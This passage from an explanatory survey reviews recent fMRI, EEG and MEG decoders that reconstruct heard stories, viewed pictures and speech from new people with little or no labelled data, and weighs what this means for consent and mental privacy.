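| 70 minutes of stories, transferred decoder | 9.2 | 60% |
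| 70 minutes of silent films, transferred decoder | 8.3 | 54% |

The person gave 70 minutes of data instead of 10 hours, or 12% as much, and the transferred decoder still reached more than half of the ceiling score. Using films instead of stories lowered the transferred decoder's score by only a tenth. These fractions compare how far the scores were from chance, so a decoder that scored 60% of the ceiling didn't necessarily recover 60% as much of the story. Tang and Huth say that the transferred decoders recovered the story's meaning less precisely and less consistently.

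Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* (2025) describes a test story whose speaker was a waitress at an ice cream parlour who didn't know where she wanted to be, except that it wasn't there. The decoder aligned on films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by something about taking orders and not liking them. It captured the dissatisfaction and the kind of work, but not the ice cream or the uncertainty about the future. Live Science also reported that decoding was only "slightly more accurate" for the reference participants. The gap is much wider in the conference scores, where the transferred decoders scored 40% to 46% below the ceiling.

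The goal participants were new only to the decoder, since each had also served as a reference and had many hours of practice in the scanner. Someone new to the scanner would probably produce noisier data, and 70 minutes of it might not adapt the decoder as well. On the other hand, the researchers did not average repeated recordings of the test story, as many decoding studies do, so the scores reflect decoding from a single hearing.

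### Agreeing to watch a film

Film alignment makes it possible to use a person's brain data for something they didn't agree to. Someone who consents to being scanned during an hour of silent Pixar shorts has, as far as they can tell, agreed to an experiment on vision. The scans don't record them hearing, reading or speaking a word. But that hour of data is enough to fit a converter, which allows a decoder trained on other people's responses to stories to extract language from the person's later scans. Tang and Huth warn that mixing kinds of stimulus "can obscure the relationship between the type of data collected" and the type that someone can decode. They call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

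A consent form that describes the material accurately is therefore not enough. A form for a film study could truthfully state that participants will watch cartoons and that researchers will study how the brain processes scenes, without giving participants any reason to think about language decoding. An ethics board that classified the recordings as visual data would also overlook that use.

Researchers can also scan the reference participants after the person they want to decode. Alignment requires two people to have seen the same film, but the viewings can be more than a decade apart. Anyone with an old scan of a person watching a known film could therefore scan volunteers watching the same film and build the converter. They would still need a second recording from that person to decode, but it could come from another part of the original session.

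Adaptation can work across different scanners. The 2026 study used three scanner models, and the laboratory had already aligned responses across them. *Through their eyes* (2024) reports that simple alignment let picture decoders work across public datasets with different magnetic field strengths and recording protocols, provided that the datasets had pictures in common. The results were often comparable to decoding within one dataset.

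It is less clear why films work for language than that they do. In Airhart's article, Huth's explanation is that the decoder picks up "something above the level of language" that the brain uses for stories of either kind, rather than language itself. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) gives this view some support. Its decoders handle both pictures and written descriptions by relying on patterns the two share, though the paper notes that single brain regions often mix shared patterns with patterns specific to one sense.

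A reviewer of the modality-agnostic study objected that successful decoding across pictures and text doesn't prove that the brain has an abstract code. The recordings may be similar because people picture a scene while reading about it, or silently describe a picture while looking at it. If film alignment depends on silent narration, viewers could resist it by not putting what they see into words, but this wouldn't help if the shared code is abstract. Someone who doesn't know about the decoder would have no reason to try, so the outcome would be the same under either explanation.

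### Less than an hour, and better with time

Seventy minutes was all the film that Tang and Huth had recorded. With as little as eight minutes of data, transferred decoders still generally outperformed ones trained from scratch. But a language decoder trained from scratch on eight minutes of fMRI would recover very little, so it is easy to outperform.

Tang and Huth's 2026 study gives a better idea of how useful a short recording is, although it tested maps of the brain and not decoded text. They scanned four people and predicted which words each voxel responds to most strongly. With 24 minutes of stories from the goal participant, the transferred map showed most of the detail in a map made from five hours of that person's own data. A map made from the 24 minutes alone was much cruder, marking as "social" all the regions that the five-hour map linked to social, mental, violent and personal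 concepts. With 20 minutes of silent film instead of stories, the transferred map still captured many of the details, except in the visual and auditory areas.

A reader who saw only the coloured maps might overestimate how well the method works. For each voxel, the researchers listed the 20 words out of 10,470 that should produce the strongest response and compared the list with one from the five-hour model. At best, the lists shared a little over 10% of their words, or about two in 20. Chance would give 0.19%, so the method clearly works. Part of the disagreement between the lists may come from noise in the five-hour model.

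Two further findings matter more for privacy. First, transferred models still beat models trained on the goal participant alone when that person had supplied over three hours of stories, so alignment is useful even when data from that person isn't very limited. Second, the models improved when the researchers added reference participants or recorded more from each one, though the gains shrank as they added more. Going from one reference participant to two helped most, and most of the improvement in predicting responses to a new story came between one and two hours of additional recordings per reference participant. None of these gains required more data from the goal participant. Tang and Huth list several other improvements that wouldn't either, including better features for describing the stimulus and better alignment algorithms.

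The Texas decoder uses an encoding model to score candidate words, so these gains should carry over to decoding. Decoders would then recover more information from the same archived 20-minute recording each year.

There is some evidence against relying on other people's data. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more from each participant improved speech decoding more than recording more participants did. Its dataset had 13.5 hours from each of eight people, and the paper limits its conclusion to roughly similar datasets. The finding is about how a laboratory should use scanning time to get the most accurate decoder. Tang and Huth's scores agree with it, since 10 hours of data from the person beat 70 minutes combined with data from two other people by a wide margin. A person who gives only an hour is therefore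 still partly protected, because the decoder is less precise, but it can still decode.

### Decoders for people with aphasia

This work is meant to help people with aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that affects about a million people in the United States. Many of them report that they know what they want to say but can't say it, and a semantic decoder might supply the words. But many also have trouble understanding speech, which makes it hard to train a decoder for them with hours of stories. Silent films avoid this problem. For the journal version of the transfer study, Tang and Huth simulated the effects of brain lesions in data from healthy participants and found that the decoder could still produce a continuous account of the story, according to Airhart.

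In a later study, *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy controls. One patient had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking, and the other had severe difficulty speaking and understanding, as well as a motor speech impairment. Everyone watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the researchers used both to align the patients with the controls. Decoders transferred from the controls to the patients recovered the gist of new films and stories. In brain areas the strokes had spared, the patients' maps of meaning resembled those of the controls.

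*Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke* (2026) reports decoders that could generate continuous text describing what participants with different kinds of aphasia were hearing, seeing or imagining. Their brains processed about as much non-linguistic information as healthy brains did, and responded to concepts in largely the same way.

*Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2026) reached a compatible result in six people with a simpler task. The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of 57 concepts. They then removed the labels from two concepts at a time and tested whether they could tell which was which from the pattern of similarities. Chance is 50%, so success is much weaker evidence than decoding running text. But the method is a useful check because it does not depend on a language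 model to produce fluent output.

These results also resolve a doubt about the transfer study, because the two patients were not experienced decoding subjects and their brains differed from the reference brains by more than ordinary variation. A converter can work despite such differences because the computer fits each voxel separately, so damage in one region doesn't affect the fit elsewhere.

The results raise an uncomfortable problem for consent, because a person can become decodable without being able to follow a spoken explanation of decoding. Someone with severe aphasia may want the technology more than anyone, yet it may be hard to ask for their consent. Tang and Huth also suggest using silent films to map meaning in children, but a child's agreement to watch a cartoon is very little evidence that they would agree to have their brain decoded.

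### Pictures from an hour of scanning

The amount of data needed to decode pictures fell in much the same way. Most of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of photographs in a 7-tesla scanner. Early decoders needed up to 40 hours of recordings from each person.

Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) cut the data needed from a new person to one hour in *MindEye2*. They trained a model on seven people and then adapted it to an eighth. A linear map, fitted separately for each person, converts that person's voxel activity into 4,096 numbers in a common space. The rest of the model is the same for everyone and turns these numbers into an embedding from CLIP, a program that gives pictures and their captions similar embeddings. An image generator then draws a picture from the embedding. The linear map does the same job as Tang and Huth's converter,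 but it maps to a common space rather than to a particular person's brain.

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025; presented at a machine learning conference in 2026) groups voxels that behave alike into clusters that are the same for every person. The model then passes information between clusters to estimate the content and coarse layout of each part of the picture. The content guides the image generator, and the layout gives it a starting point. With one hour of data from a new person, the researchers report results comparable to those of existing methods trained on 40 hours.

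The fortyfold reduction in recording time comes from comparing Brain-IT with older methods, so it doesn't show that the other 39 hours would add nothing to Brain-IT. Convincing detail may also come from the image generator's learned prior rather than the brain recording. The layout estimate is meant to limit this by tying the picture to what the person saw.

### Fifteen minutes with a headset

An hour in a 7-tesla scanner still takes considerable effort. In *ENIGMA*, Kneeland, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used EEG instead and report that their picture decoder adapts to a new person with as little as 15 minutes of data. They trained it on 30 people from two datasets. Ten wore a research system that costs about $60,000, and 20 wore a 32-electrode headset that costs about $2,200.

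Kneeland and colleagues say that MindEye2's linear alignment doesn't transfer well to EEG, because the signal is noisier and its layout varies more between people. They therefore put the person-specific linear layer deeper in the model, after filters shared by everyone have reduced the EEG recording to 184 numbers. The layer converts these into another 184 numbers, which a shared network turns into a CLIP embedding for the image generator. The person-specific layer has about 34,000 weights, few enough to fit quickly. After a 15-minute calibration, adapting the decoder takes as little as two minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

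Earlier EEG decoders of this kind needed hours of data from each person. Training ENIGMA on other people's recordings first lets it adapt to a new person faster, but when the researchers used all the data available from the new person, the adapted version did no better than one trained on that person alone.

The laboratory conditions were favourable. Volunteers watched pictures shown in quick succession, and each of the 200 test pictures appeared 80 times, which lets researchers average out noise. Hardly anyone sees the same picture 80 times outside an experiment. Kneeland and colleagues say that their reconstructions generally show the right kind of object, such as oranges, sheep or furniture. However, the pictures they present as typical are among the best, and the median and worst cases are in an appendix. Four of the six authors work for Alljoined, a company that shares its name with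 the headset dataset, and the paper's stated goal is practical consumer and clinical use.

### Two hundred examples and no retraining

All the decoders above adjust some of their weights to fit the new person. BrainCoDec, the system in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, keeps its weights fixed. It works in two stages, using example pictures and the brain responses to them much as a language model uses examples in a prompt.

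The first stage builds an encoding model of each voxel. A network *T* receives a set of pictures that the person saw, together with that voxel's response to each, and estimates how the voxel responds to pictures in general:

description of voxel *k* = *T*( (picture 1, response of *k*), (picture 2, response of *k*), … )

The second stage decodes a new picture. For every voxel, the system pairs the description from the first stage with the voxel's response to the unknown picture. A second network *P* takes all the pairs at once and estimates the picture's embedding:

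estimated picture = *P*( (description of voxel 1, its response now), (description of voxel 2, its response now), … )

If a voxel's description shows that it responds strongly to faces, and it is responding strongly now, that is evidence that the picture contains a face. Combining evidence from many voxels narrows down what the picture shows. The order and number of voxels don't matter, so the second stage works on brains of different sizes without matching their anatomy. The new person doesn't need to have seen the same pictures as anyone else, which functional alignment normally requires.

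The researchers trained the system on three people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested it on a fourth, repeating this for four people. Given 200 example pictures, it ranked the right picture first 22.7% of the time on average and in the top five 54.0% of the time. If the scores use the same pool of 907 candidate pictures as one illustration in the paper, the chance of ranking the right picture first by guessing is about 0.1%.

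For comparison, the researchers ran MindEye2 on the same people with anatomical alignment only, and it ranked the right picture first 3.3% of the time. This comparison puts MindEye2 at a disadvantage, since it was designed to use an hour of data from each new person.

Two other comparisons show where the accuracy comes from. All three versions below had 200 examples from the person being tested.

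| What the researchers trained the second stage on | Average top-1 retrieval |
|---|---|
| Simulated voxels only | 3.1% |
| Simulated voxels and other people's scans | 22.7% |
| The same, plus scans of the person being tested | 27.2% |

Most of the gain came from other people's brain data. If a person had refused to contribute to training, the system's accuracy on them would have fallen by only about a sixth, as long as someone had obtained the 200 examples.

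BrainCoDec also worked on data from a different scanner. The researchers tested it on three people from another dataset, recorded at lower field strength with larger voxels. Given only 20 example pictures, it picked the right picture out of 20 candidates 31% of the time, where chance is 5%. Results varied widely, and accuracy fell to 14%, still above chance, when the researchers used a different vision model to describe the pictures.

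BrainCoDec saves the person less time than "200 pictures" might suggest. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw about 10,000 pictures up to three times each over roughly 40 hours. At that pace, showing 200 pictures three times takes about 48 minutes, not much less than the hour that MindEye2 and Brain-IT need. The 20-picture test showed each picture four times, with showings 10 seconds apart, which takes at least 13 minutes. The researchers also discarded voxels with a poor signal, and finding those voxels requires repeated recordings of the same person. BrainCoDec mainly saves the work of retraining, which helps someone who wants to decode many people but makes little difference to the people being decoded.

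### What the new person still has to do

All of these systems need some data from the new person. They differ mainly in how long the recording takes and what equipment it requires. Decoders that work without labelled data are a separate development.

| Decoder | What the new person does | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Huth, stories | Lies still in a scanner and follows stories | 70 minutes |
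| Tang and Huth, films | Lies still in a scanner and watches silent films | 70 minutes |
| MindEye2 and Brain-IT | Lies still in a scanner and looks at photographs | 1 hour |
| BrainCoDec | Lies still in a scanner and looks at 200 photographs | 48 minutes |
| ENIGMA | Wears an EEG headset and looks at pictures | 15 minutes |

Tang and Huth respond to the privacy worry by saying that decoding across people still requires alignment data "collected with cooperation from the goal participant". That is accurate, but this cooperation is not the willing participation that Airhart describes, because a person can keep still and watch a film without knowing what the recording is for.

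Pereira's practical argument about 16 hours in a scanner also becomes much weaker. An hour is a plausible length for a medical scan or a paid experiment, and someone could mistake 15 minutes with a headset for a game.

People who do know the purpose can spoil the alignment data by closing their eyes, moving or thinking about something else, so that the converter links the film to the wrong activity. None of these studies tested how much distraction that would take, or whether an experimenter would notice. An experimenter could easily check by fitting the converter on part of the film, seeing how well it predicts the rest, and repeating the session if it does badly. People can also resist during decoding. Airhart reports that if participants think other thoughts at that point, the results are unusable, as with the original decoder.

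## Decoding people who have supplied no labelled data

Tang and Huth argued that decoding still requires cooperation because a transferred decoder needs alignment data from the new person. Even BrainCoDec, which works without retraining, needs labelled examples. Since October 2025, however, researchers have published three picture decoders that need no labelled data from the person. Two are zero-shot, and the third needs only unlabelled recordings from the person for calibration. If such decoders work well, people can no longer protect themselves by refusing to help train one.

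### Removing identity from a brain scan

*ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a picture decoder on four of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each time training it on the other seven. The test pictures were absent from the training data.

A network first turns each scan into a set of features. A second network, the extractor, picks out the features that should be the same for everyone, and subtraction gives the rest:

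person-specific part = all features − shared part

A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the shared part which of the seven people it came from. Training measures its failure as

loss = −log(probability the discriminator gives to the right person)

Adversarial training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and the extractor to raise it. When the discriminator does no better than chance, it gives each person a probability of 1/7, and the loss is about 1.95. The shared part then contains nothing the discriminator can use to identify anyone.

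Removing information about the person's identity can also damage the information about the picture. To limit this, another network is trained to rebuild the original scan from the full set of features, and further training moves information about the picture from the person-specific part to the shared part. ZEBRA converts the shared part into a CLIP embedding, which guides an image generator.

A brain recording is easier to decode with other people's data when it contains less information about whose brain it came from. Removing identity therefore makes people less protected here, although researchers usually do it to protect them. In a test on one participant, adding the adversarial step that removes identity raised the CLIP score from 63.2% to 66.8%, and the complete method reached 72.3%.

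The CLIP score is a form of two-way identification (chance is 50%) in which CLIP judges whether the reconstruction is closer to the true picture or a wrong one. The Inception score uses another image-recognition program instead. These are the averages over the four people:

| Labelled data from the person | Decoder | CLIP score | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | NeuroPictor, an earlier decoder, without adaptation | 66.0% | 62.5% |
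| None | ZEBRA | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| 1 hour | MindEye2 | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| 1 hour | MindTuner | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 40 hours | Various | 82.1% to 94.7% | 83.8% to 95.6% |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for ZEBRA on several other measures, but they match the results for one participant.

ZEBRA's CLIP score is 21.5 points above chance, about two thirds of MindTuner's margin and half that of the best 40-hour decoder. Two-way scores also make a weak decoder look closer to a strong one than it is. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a decoder that scores 71.5% with two candidates would pick the right one out of 100 about 6% of the time, compared with about 42% for a decoder that scores 94.7%.

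Wang and colleagues say that ZEBRA is comparable to fully trained decoders on several measures. Their example is SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure. ZEBRA scored 0.375, the same as NeuroPictor with 40 hours of the person's data. But SSIM is a poor guide to whether a picture shows the right thing. Among the 40-hour decoders, MindBridge had the best CLIP score, which measures similarity of content, but its SSIM was only 0.263. Unadapted NeuroPictor had a higher SSIM, 0.297, despite doing far worse on content.

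When ZEBRA fails, it typically produces a picture of the wrong thing, especially if the true object is rare. As with decoded text, the wrong results can look as plausible as the correct ones.

### Separating the picture from the person, the dataset and noise

ZEBRA's training and test data all came from one dataset, collected with one procedure. Three months later, in *The Pictorial Cortex*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined four public datasets, totalling 219 people and 816,660 pairs of recordings and pictures. They projected every scan onto a standard map of the brain's surface and kept only the visual areas.

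A stranger's scan is hard to decode because, in the raw recordings, one person's responses to two different pictures resemble each other more closely than different people's responses to the same picture do. The Pictorial Cortex therefore treats a brain response as a combination of the picture, the person, the dataset it came from, and noise that changes from one viewing to the next. Including the dataset lets the decoder account for differences between scanners and procedures.

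During training the system knows who was scanned and in which dataset. A network called the Factorizer uses this to separate each response into a picture code and a noise code. A second network, the Compositor, puts the parts back together:

response → (picture code, noise code), given the person and dataset

(picture code, noise code, person, dataset) → response

Rebuilding the response doesn't prove that the parts have been separated correctly, because the picture code could still contain information about the person. The researchers prevent this by swapping codes. Suppose Anna and Ben look at the same photograph of a horse. The Compositor receives Ben's picture code with Anna's noise code, identity and dataset, and has to reproduce Anna's scan. Anything specific to Ben in his picture code makes the result worse, so training removes it.

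The system has no learned identity for a stranger, so it uses a placeholder, which it is trained to handle by having 5% of the identities replaced with it during training. It then generates imitation scans that estimate how each training participant from the same dataset would have responded to the picture the stranger saw. It extracts a picture code from each imitation, averages the codes, and gives the average to an image generator. Averaging reduces the effect of any one identity that fits the stranger poorly.

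Huo and colleagues kept 13 people out of training, ten from one dataset and one from each of the others.

| Dataset | People decoded | What they saw | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 1 | Photographs, usually three times each | 77.5% |
| Human Connectome Project | 10 | Film clips | 77.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 1 | Photographs | 68.3% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 1 | Photographs | 61.8% |
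| Average | | | 71.2% |

The Pictorial Cortex averaged 71.2%, while three earlier decoders retrained on the same combined data averaged between 56.5% and 60.6%. ZEBRA averaged 71.5%, but The Pictorial Cortex's average includes harder datasets. Both groups tested participant 1 of the Natural Scenes Dataset, for whom The Pictorial Cortex scored 77.5% and ZEBRA 72.3%. The 77.5% is within two points of MindEye2's average with an hour of each person's own data, though the tests were not identical.

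The weakest result is close to chance. Huo and colleagues suggest that the Natural Scenes Dataset did best because its signal is cleaner and its participants saw the pictures repeatedly. The film result also needs some caution, because its 100 test frames come from the same four clips as the training frames, and frames from one film can look very similar.

All 13 people were new to the decoder but came from datasets it had been trained on. The system was given the source dataset of each scan and used that dataset's training pictures to set the scale of its picture codes. A scan from an unfamiliar hospital would have neither advantage, and the study didn't test how much accuracy would fall.

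### Calibrating a decoder without labels

EEG is easier to collect than fMRI, but zero-shot decoding works worse with its weaker signal. Zuo, Li and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *CHORUS* that a set of unlabelled EEG recordings from the new person can make up much of the difference. They used recordings from ten people who looked at pictures while wearing a 63-channel research EEG system. For each person in turn, they trained the decoder on the other nine.

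The decoder turns each EEG response into an embedding and looks for the picture with the most similar embedding. Earlier methods of unlabelled calibration moved the new person's responses directly towards the pictures. Zuo and colleagues move them towards other people's average responses first. The reason is easiest to see in their model of a response:

response of person *p* to picture *i* = *v*(*i*) + *δ*(*i*) + *e*(*p*, *i*)

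Here *v* is the picture's embedding, *δ* is a deviation from it that everyone shares, and *e* is peculiar to the person. If *e* has an average squared length of *η*², the expected squared distance from a new person's response is

- to the picture: |*δ*|² + *η*²
- to one other person's response: 2*η*²
- to the average response of *S* other people: *η*² + *η*²/*S*

If |*δ*|² is 6 and *η*² is 9, the new response is at a squared distance of 15 from the picture and 18 from another person's response, but only 10 from the average of nine people. Averaging cancels most of the individual quirks and keeps the shared deviation. The recordings fit this pattern. On a similarity scale that runs up to 1, a new person's responses scored 0.59 with the pictures, 0.58 with a typical other person and 0.72 with the average of nine people. Zuo and colleagues point out that the shared deviation may come partly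 from errors in the decoder rather than from the brain, but the method can use it either way.

The other nine people never have to see the test pictures. From their responses to the training pictures, the researchers learn to predict the average response to any new picture from its visual features. This gives a predicted response for each of 200 candidate pictures. The new person's 200 unlabelled responses then go through these steps:

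1. The program shifts all the responses together, so that their centre matches the centre of the other people's responses.
2. It makes tentative pairs of responses and predictions. A pair counts for more if the two are similar and also have similar neighbours.
3. It finds the rotation that best lines up the pairs.
4. It gives every response a different candidate, choosing the combination with the highest total similarity. It then fits the rotation again, and repeats this until the pairs stop changing.
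5. It aligns the shifted and rotated responses to the pictures themselves in much the same way.
6. It ranks the candidates for each response separately, so two responses can now lead to the same picture.

This is similar to identifying stars in a photograph taken at an unknown angle. The stars have no labels, but their pattern fits a star map at only one angle. A rotation also keeps the distances between responses the same, so the program cannot distort the pattern to force a fit. Zuo and colleagues got worse results when they tried more flexible transformations.

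Accuracy rises at each stage. The figures are top-1 retrieval among 200 pictures, where chance is 0.5%.

| Stage | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 28.2% |
| Scores corrected for pictures that match too many responses | 39.2% |
| Responses shifted | 46.0% |
| First rotation | 62.5% |
| Pairs and rotation refined | 69.5% |
| Responses aligned to the pictures | 78.4% |

About 11 of the 50 points gained therefore come from a correction to the scores, which also draws on the whole set of responses. When the researchers aligned directly to the pictures, without the other people's responses, accuracy reached 67.5%. The full method worked on everyone in the study, with individual results ranging from 63% to 90%.

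It did much worse on consumer-grade EEG. On the 32-electrode headset recordings also used for ENIGMA, top-1 accuracy averaged over 20 people rose from 10.5% to 20.2%, which is 40 times chance.

Zuo and colleagues also tried calibrating with 200 labelled responses from the new person. Accuracy was 60.4%, well below the 78.4% they reached without labels. The comparison is uneven, because each labelled response was averaged over four showings of a picture and each unlabelled one over 80, and the unlabelled method calibrated on the same responses it had to identify. Still, withholding labels may protect a person less than withholding clean, repeated recordings.

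### What unlabelled calibration takes for granted

CHORUS needs a list of candidate pictures that includes every one the person saw. When the researchers added 800 pictures that nobody had looked at, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 33.3%. That is still more than 300 times chance, but a list covering what people see in everyday life might need millions of pictures.

In a separate test in the same study, the researchers reconstructed pictures from EEG without using the candidates for calibration. Instead, they aligned the subject's responses to other people's average responses to the training pictures. This raised the CLIP score only from 68.2% to 72.0%, so calibration helps far less without a list of candidates than the jump from 28% to 78% suggests.

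The pairing step also assumes that each response belongs to a different candidate. This holds in the main test, which has one averaged response to each of 200 pictures. Accuracy was 61.1% with responses to only 100 of the pictures and 53.2% with responses to 50, so the method tolerates missing responses. The assumption would fail in everyday life, because people look at some things more than once and see others that aren't on the list of candidates.

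Those averaged responses also require a lot of viewing, since showing 200 pictures 80 times each takes 16,000 presentations, or nearly an hour at five a second. Accuracy was 23.5% with four showings of each picture and 58.1% with 20. Averaging also requires knowing which recordings belong to the same picture, but not which picture it was. That is less than a full label, but it is still information about what the person was seeing.

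These conditions limit who would benefit from the method. Anyone who shows a person pictures in a laboratory knows the order of the pictures, and so already has the labels. Unlabelled calibration would be more useful to someone who obtained an EEG recording without the log of what was on the screen. But without the log, they would have trouble grouping repeated showings of the same picture, so their accuracy would be closer to the four-showing figure, or worse.

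Calibrating on one set of pictures also improves decoding of others. Zuo and colleagues calibrated on half of the test pictures, fixed every setting, and decoded responses to the other half. Top-1 accuracy among 100 candidates was 75.1%, compared with 50.1% without calibration. A person who once looked through a known set of pictures could therefore be easier to decode later, when looking at something else. In a similar test, calibrating on 75 pictures worked nearly as well as calibrating on 100, but calibrating on only two gave worse results than not calibrating at all.

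In the study's fMRI test, the method raised average top-1 accuracy among 1,000 pictures from 65.8% to 84.6%. The test used MindEye2 decoders that had already trained on one labelled session from each person, so it doesn't show that fMRI decoding can work without labels.

### Heard speech from new listeners

Speech decoders still depend more on the person than picture decoders do. The 2025 network from d'Ascoli and colleagues needed a layer fitted to each listener. In *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on all but one of the people in a dataset and then adapted it to the remaining person. The decoder had to identify which three-second segment of a story that person had been listening to.

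The last column below shows what happened when the researchers left out the adaptation.

| Recordings | Candidate segments | Top-10 accuracy, adapted to the person | Top-10 chance | People decoded above chance without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, MEG | 1,024 | 61.3% | 1.0% | 1 of 3 |
| Chinese, EEG | 128 | 43.0% | 7.8% | 12 of 25 |
| English, EEG | 128 | 39.9% | 7.8% | 8 of 19 |

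The adapted scores depend on a lot of personal data. The researchers used 70% of each person's recordings for adaptation, or about seven hours per person in the MEG dataset. Without any of it, the decoder beat chance in 21 of 47 people. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce two or three such results, so some of what the network learns applies to people it has no data from. But it didn't beat chance in more than half of them, and a statistically significant result doesn't mean that the decoder was accurate enough to be useful.

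Zhang and Chen combined MEG and fMRI recordings of 12 people who had listened to the same Chinese speech. After adaptation to each listener's labelled data, their decoder ranked the right speech segment first among 128 candidates 43.5% of the time. They report no zero-shot result.

Recognising single words is a step closer to producing text. In *LibriBrain100*, Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) released 104 hours of MEG from 33 people listening to speech. About 80 hours come from one person, who heard all the Sherlock Holmes books, 30 podcast stories and thousands of test sentences. The other 32 each spent about 40 minutes listening to two chapters of one Holmes novel. The researchers adapted an existing network, pretrained on MEG from about 800 people, to recognise 50 words. They counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the network's top ten, so chance is 20%.

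Adding the 80-hour listener's data raised decoding accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points, and the gain was consistent across them. The amount of data from those 32 people seemed to matter much less. Accuracy was similar whether the network adapted to about 40, 20 or 10 minutes of data, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But each amount came from a different group of 10 to 12 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

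Ten minutes of labelled data may work about as well as 40, and a competition built on the dataset tests how well a decoder does with none. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that includes eight additional listeners for whom the organisers release no training data. Entrants receive these people's test recordings without labels and have to predict which of 50 words each person was hearing. The previous year's competition used a single listener, and its tasks were to detect speech and identify individual speech sounds.

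Even a decoder with a perfect score on this task would be far from producing open-ended text. Having the right word in its top ten every time would still leave ten options per word, or ten billion versions of a ten-word sentence. A language model could rule out most of these, but only by relying on its generative prior. Like d'Ascoli and colleagues' network, the decoder also needs the start time of each word, which is hard to find out without the audio.

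The 50-word list is a further limit. To compare decoders with different vocabularies, the organisers use a measure that works like this:

information per word = share of everyday words on the list × information gained about a listed word

Perfectly identifying one of 50 equally likely words would give 5.6 bits of information. If the list covered only 40% of the words people use, the average would fall to 2.3 bits per word, because the other 60% would give no information.

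The organisers think current non-invasive systems cannot decode open-vocabulary text from speech-related brain activity, although they cite a 2025 study that was the first to achieve word error rates significantly better than chance. By comparison, an implant they cite got only 2.5% of words wrong. The *LibriBrain100* paper omits a text-decoding baseline because Mantegna and colleagues judged no single result would be stable enough to serve as a benchmark.

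### Which parts of cooperation these methods remove

Of the five parts of cooperation, these methods remove only the need to supply labelled data, and the speech decoders remove it only partly.

| Method | Labelled data from the person | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA | None | Lie still in a scanner and look at pictures |
| The Pictorial Cortex | None | Lie still in a scanner and look at pictures or a film |
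| CHORUS | None | Wear an EEG cap and look at known pictures many times |
| Zhang and colleagues, without adaptation | None, but it fails on most people | Keep still and listen to a story |
| Zhang and Chen | Most of a long recording | Keep still and listen, in two kinds of scanner |
| LibriBrain100 | About 10 minutes | Sit in a shielded room and listen |

The need to keep still has eased slightly for MEG. In *LibriBrain100*, coils on each listener's head tracked its position, and software corrected the recordings for movement. The researchers still told people to move as little as possible. They also asked five questions after each chapter to check that the 32 listeners had paid attention.

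None of these studies tested anyone who was trying to resist. Zero-shot decoding removes one opportunity to resist, because there is no alignment session to spoil. With CHORUS, a person can still spoil the calibration by looking away from the pictures, because their responses would then match nothing on the list.

The simplest way to defeat a picture decoder is to close one's eyes. An observer would notice, but the decoder would have no picture to recover. This does not help people whose brain activity has already been recorded. The ten film watchers whose recordings The Pictorial Cortex decoded had kept still and watched attentively for another research project, and the decoder needed nothing more from them.

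## Models trained on recordings from many people

A brain foundation model is a large model pretrained on recordings from many people and then adapted to many tasks. ZEBRA used data from seven people and The Pictorial Cortex used data from about 200, but neither matched decoders that had an hour of labelled data from the person being decoded. If recordings from thousands of people could close this gap, a decoder would need nothing from a new person except the recording to be decoded. Training on more people does improve decoding for new people, but the size of the improvement depends on what the decoder is meant to recover.

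### How pretraining works

The most common method needs no labels. Sümer-Arpak, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe it in a review, *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*. A program cuts each recording into short pieces, such as one second from one electrode, hides some of them, and trains a network to fill them in from the rest. In a simple version, training minimises

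loss = Σ (hidden piece − predicted piece)², summed over the hidden pieces

The training targets come from the recording itself, so researchers can use an EEG from a sleep clinic or an epilepsy ward even if nobody noted what the patient was seeing or hearing. But filling a gap in the recording mostly requires learning how brain rhythms continue and how signals from neighbouring electrodes vary together. A network can probably do this well without representing which word the person heard, because one word changes the signal very little.

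To adapt the network to a task, researchers add a small output layer and train it on labelled examples. They can retrain the rest of the network at the same time, update only a small share of its weights, or leave it unchanged. Someone has to supply the labelled examples, but it doesn't have to be the person they want to decode.

The fMRI models in the review include BrainLM, Brain-JEPA and NeuroSTORM. Researchers have mainly used them to predict diagnoses and personal characteristics, not what a person saw or heard.

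### Predicting a stranger's brain responses

Researchers at Meta instead pretrain an encoding model. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) predicts fMRI responses to films from their video, sound and text. It won the 2025 Algonauts contest in brain prediction, against 262 other teams. The group published TRIBE v2 in May 2026 in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026).

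In TRIBE v2, existing AI models turn the video, sound and text into embeddings, and another network combines these over time to predict activity across the brain. The team trained it on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 others, so most of the "720 subjects" in the paper's summary are test subjects.

TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average brain response without any data from that group. For films that volunteers watched for the Human Connectome Project, a large archive of brain scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average. The median volunteer's scan had only about half that correlation with the group average.

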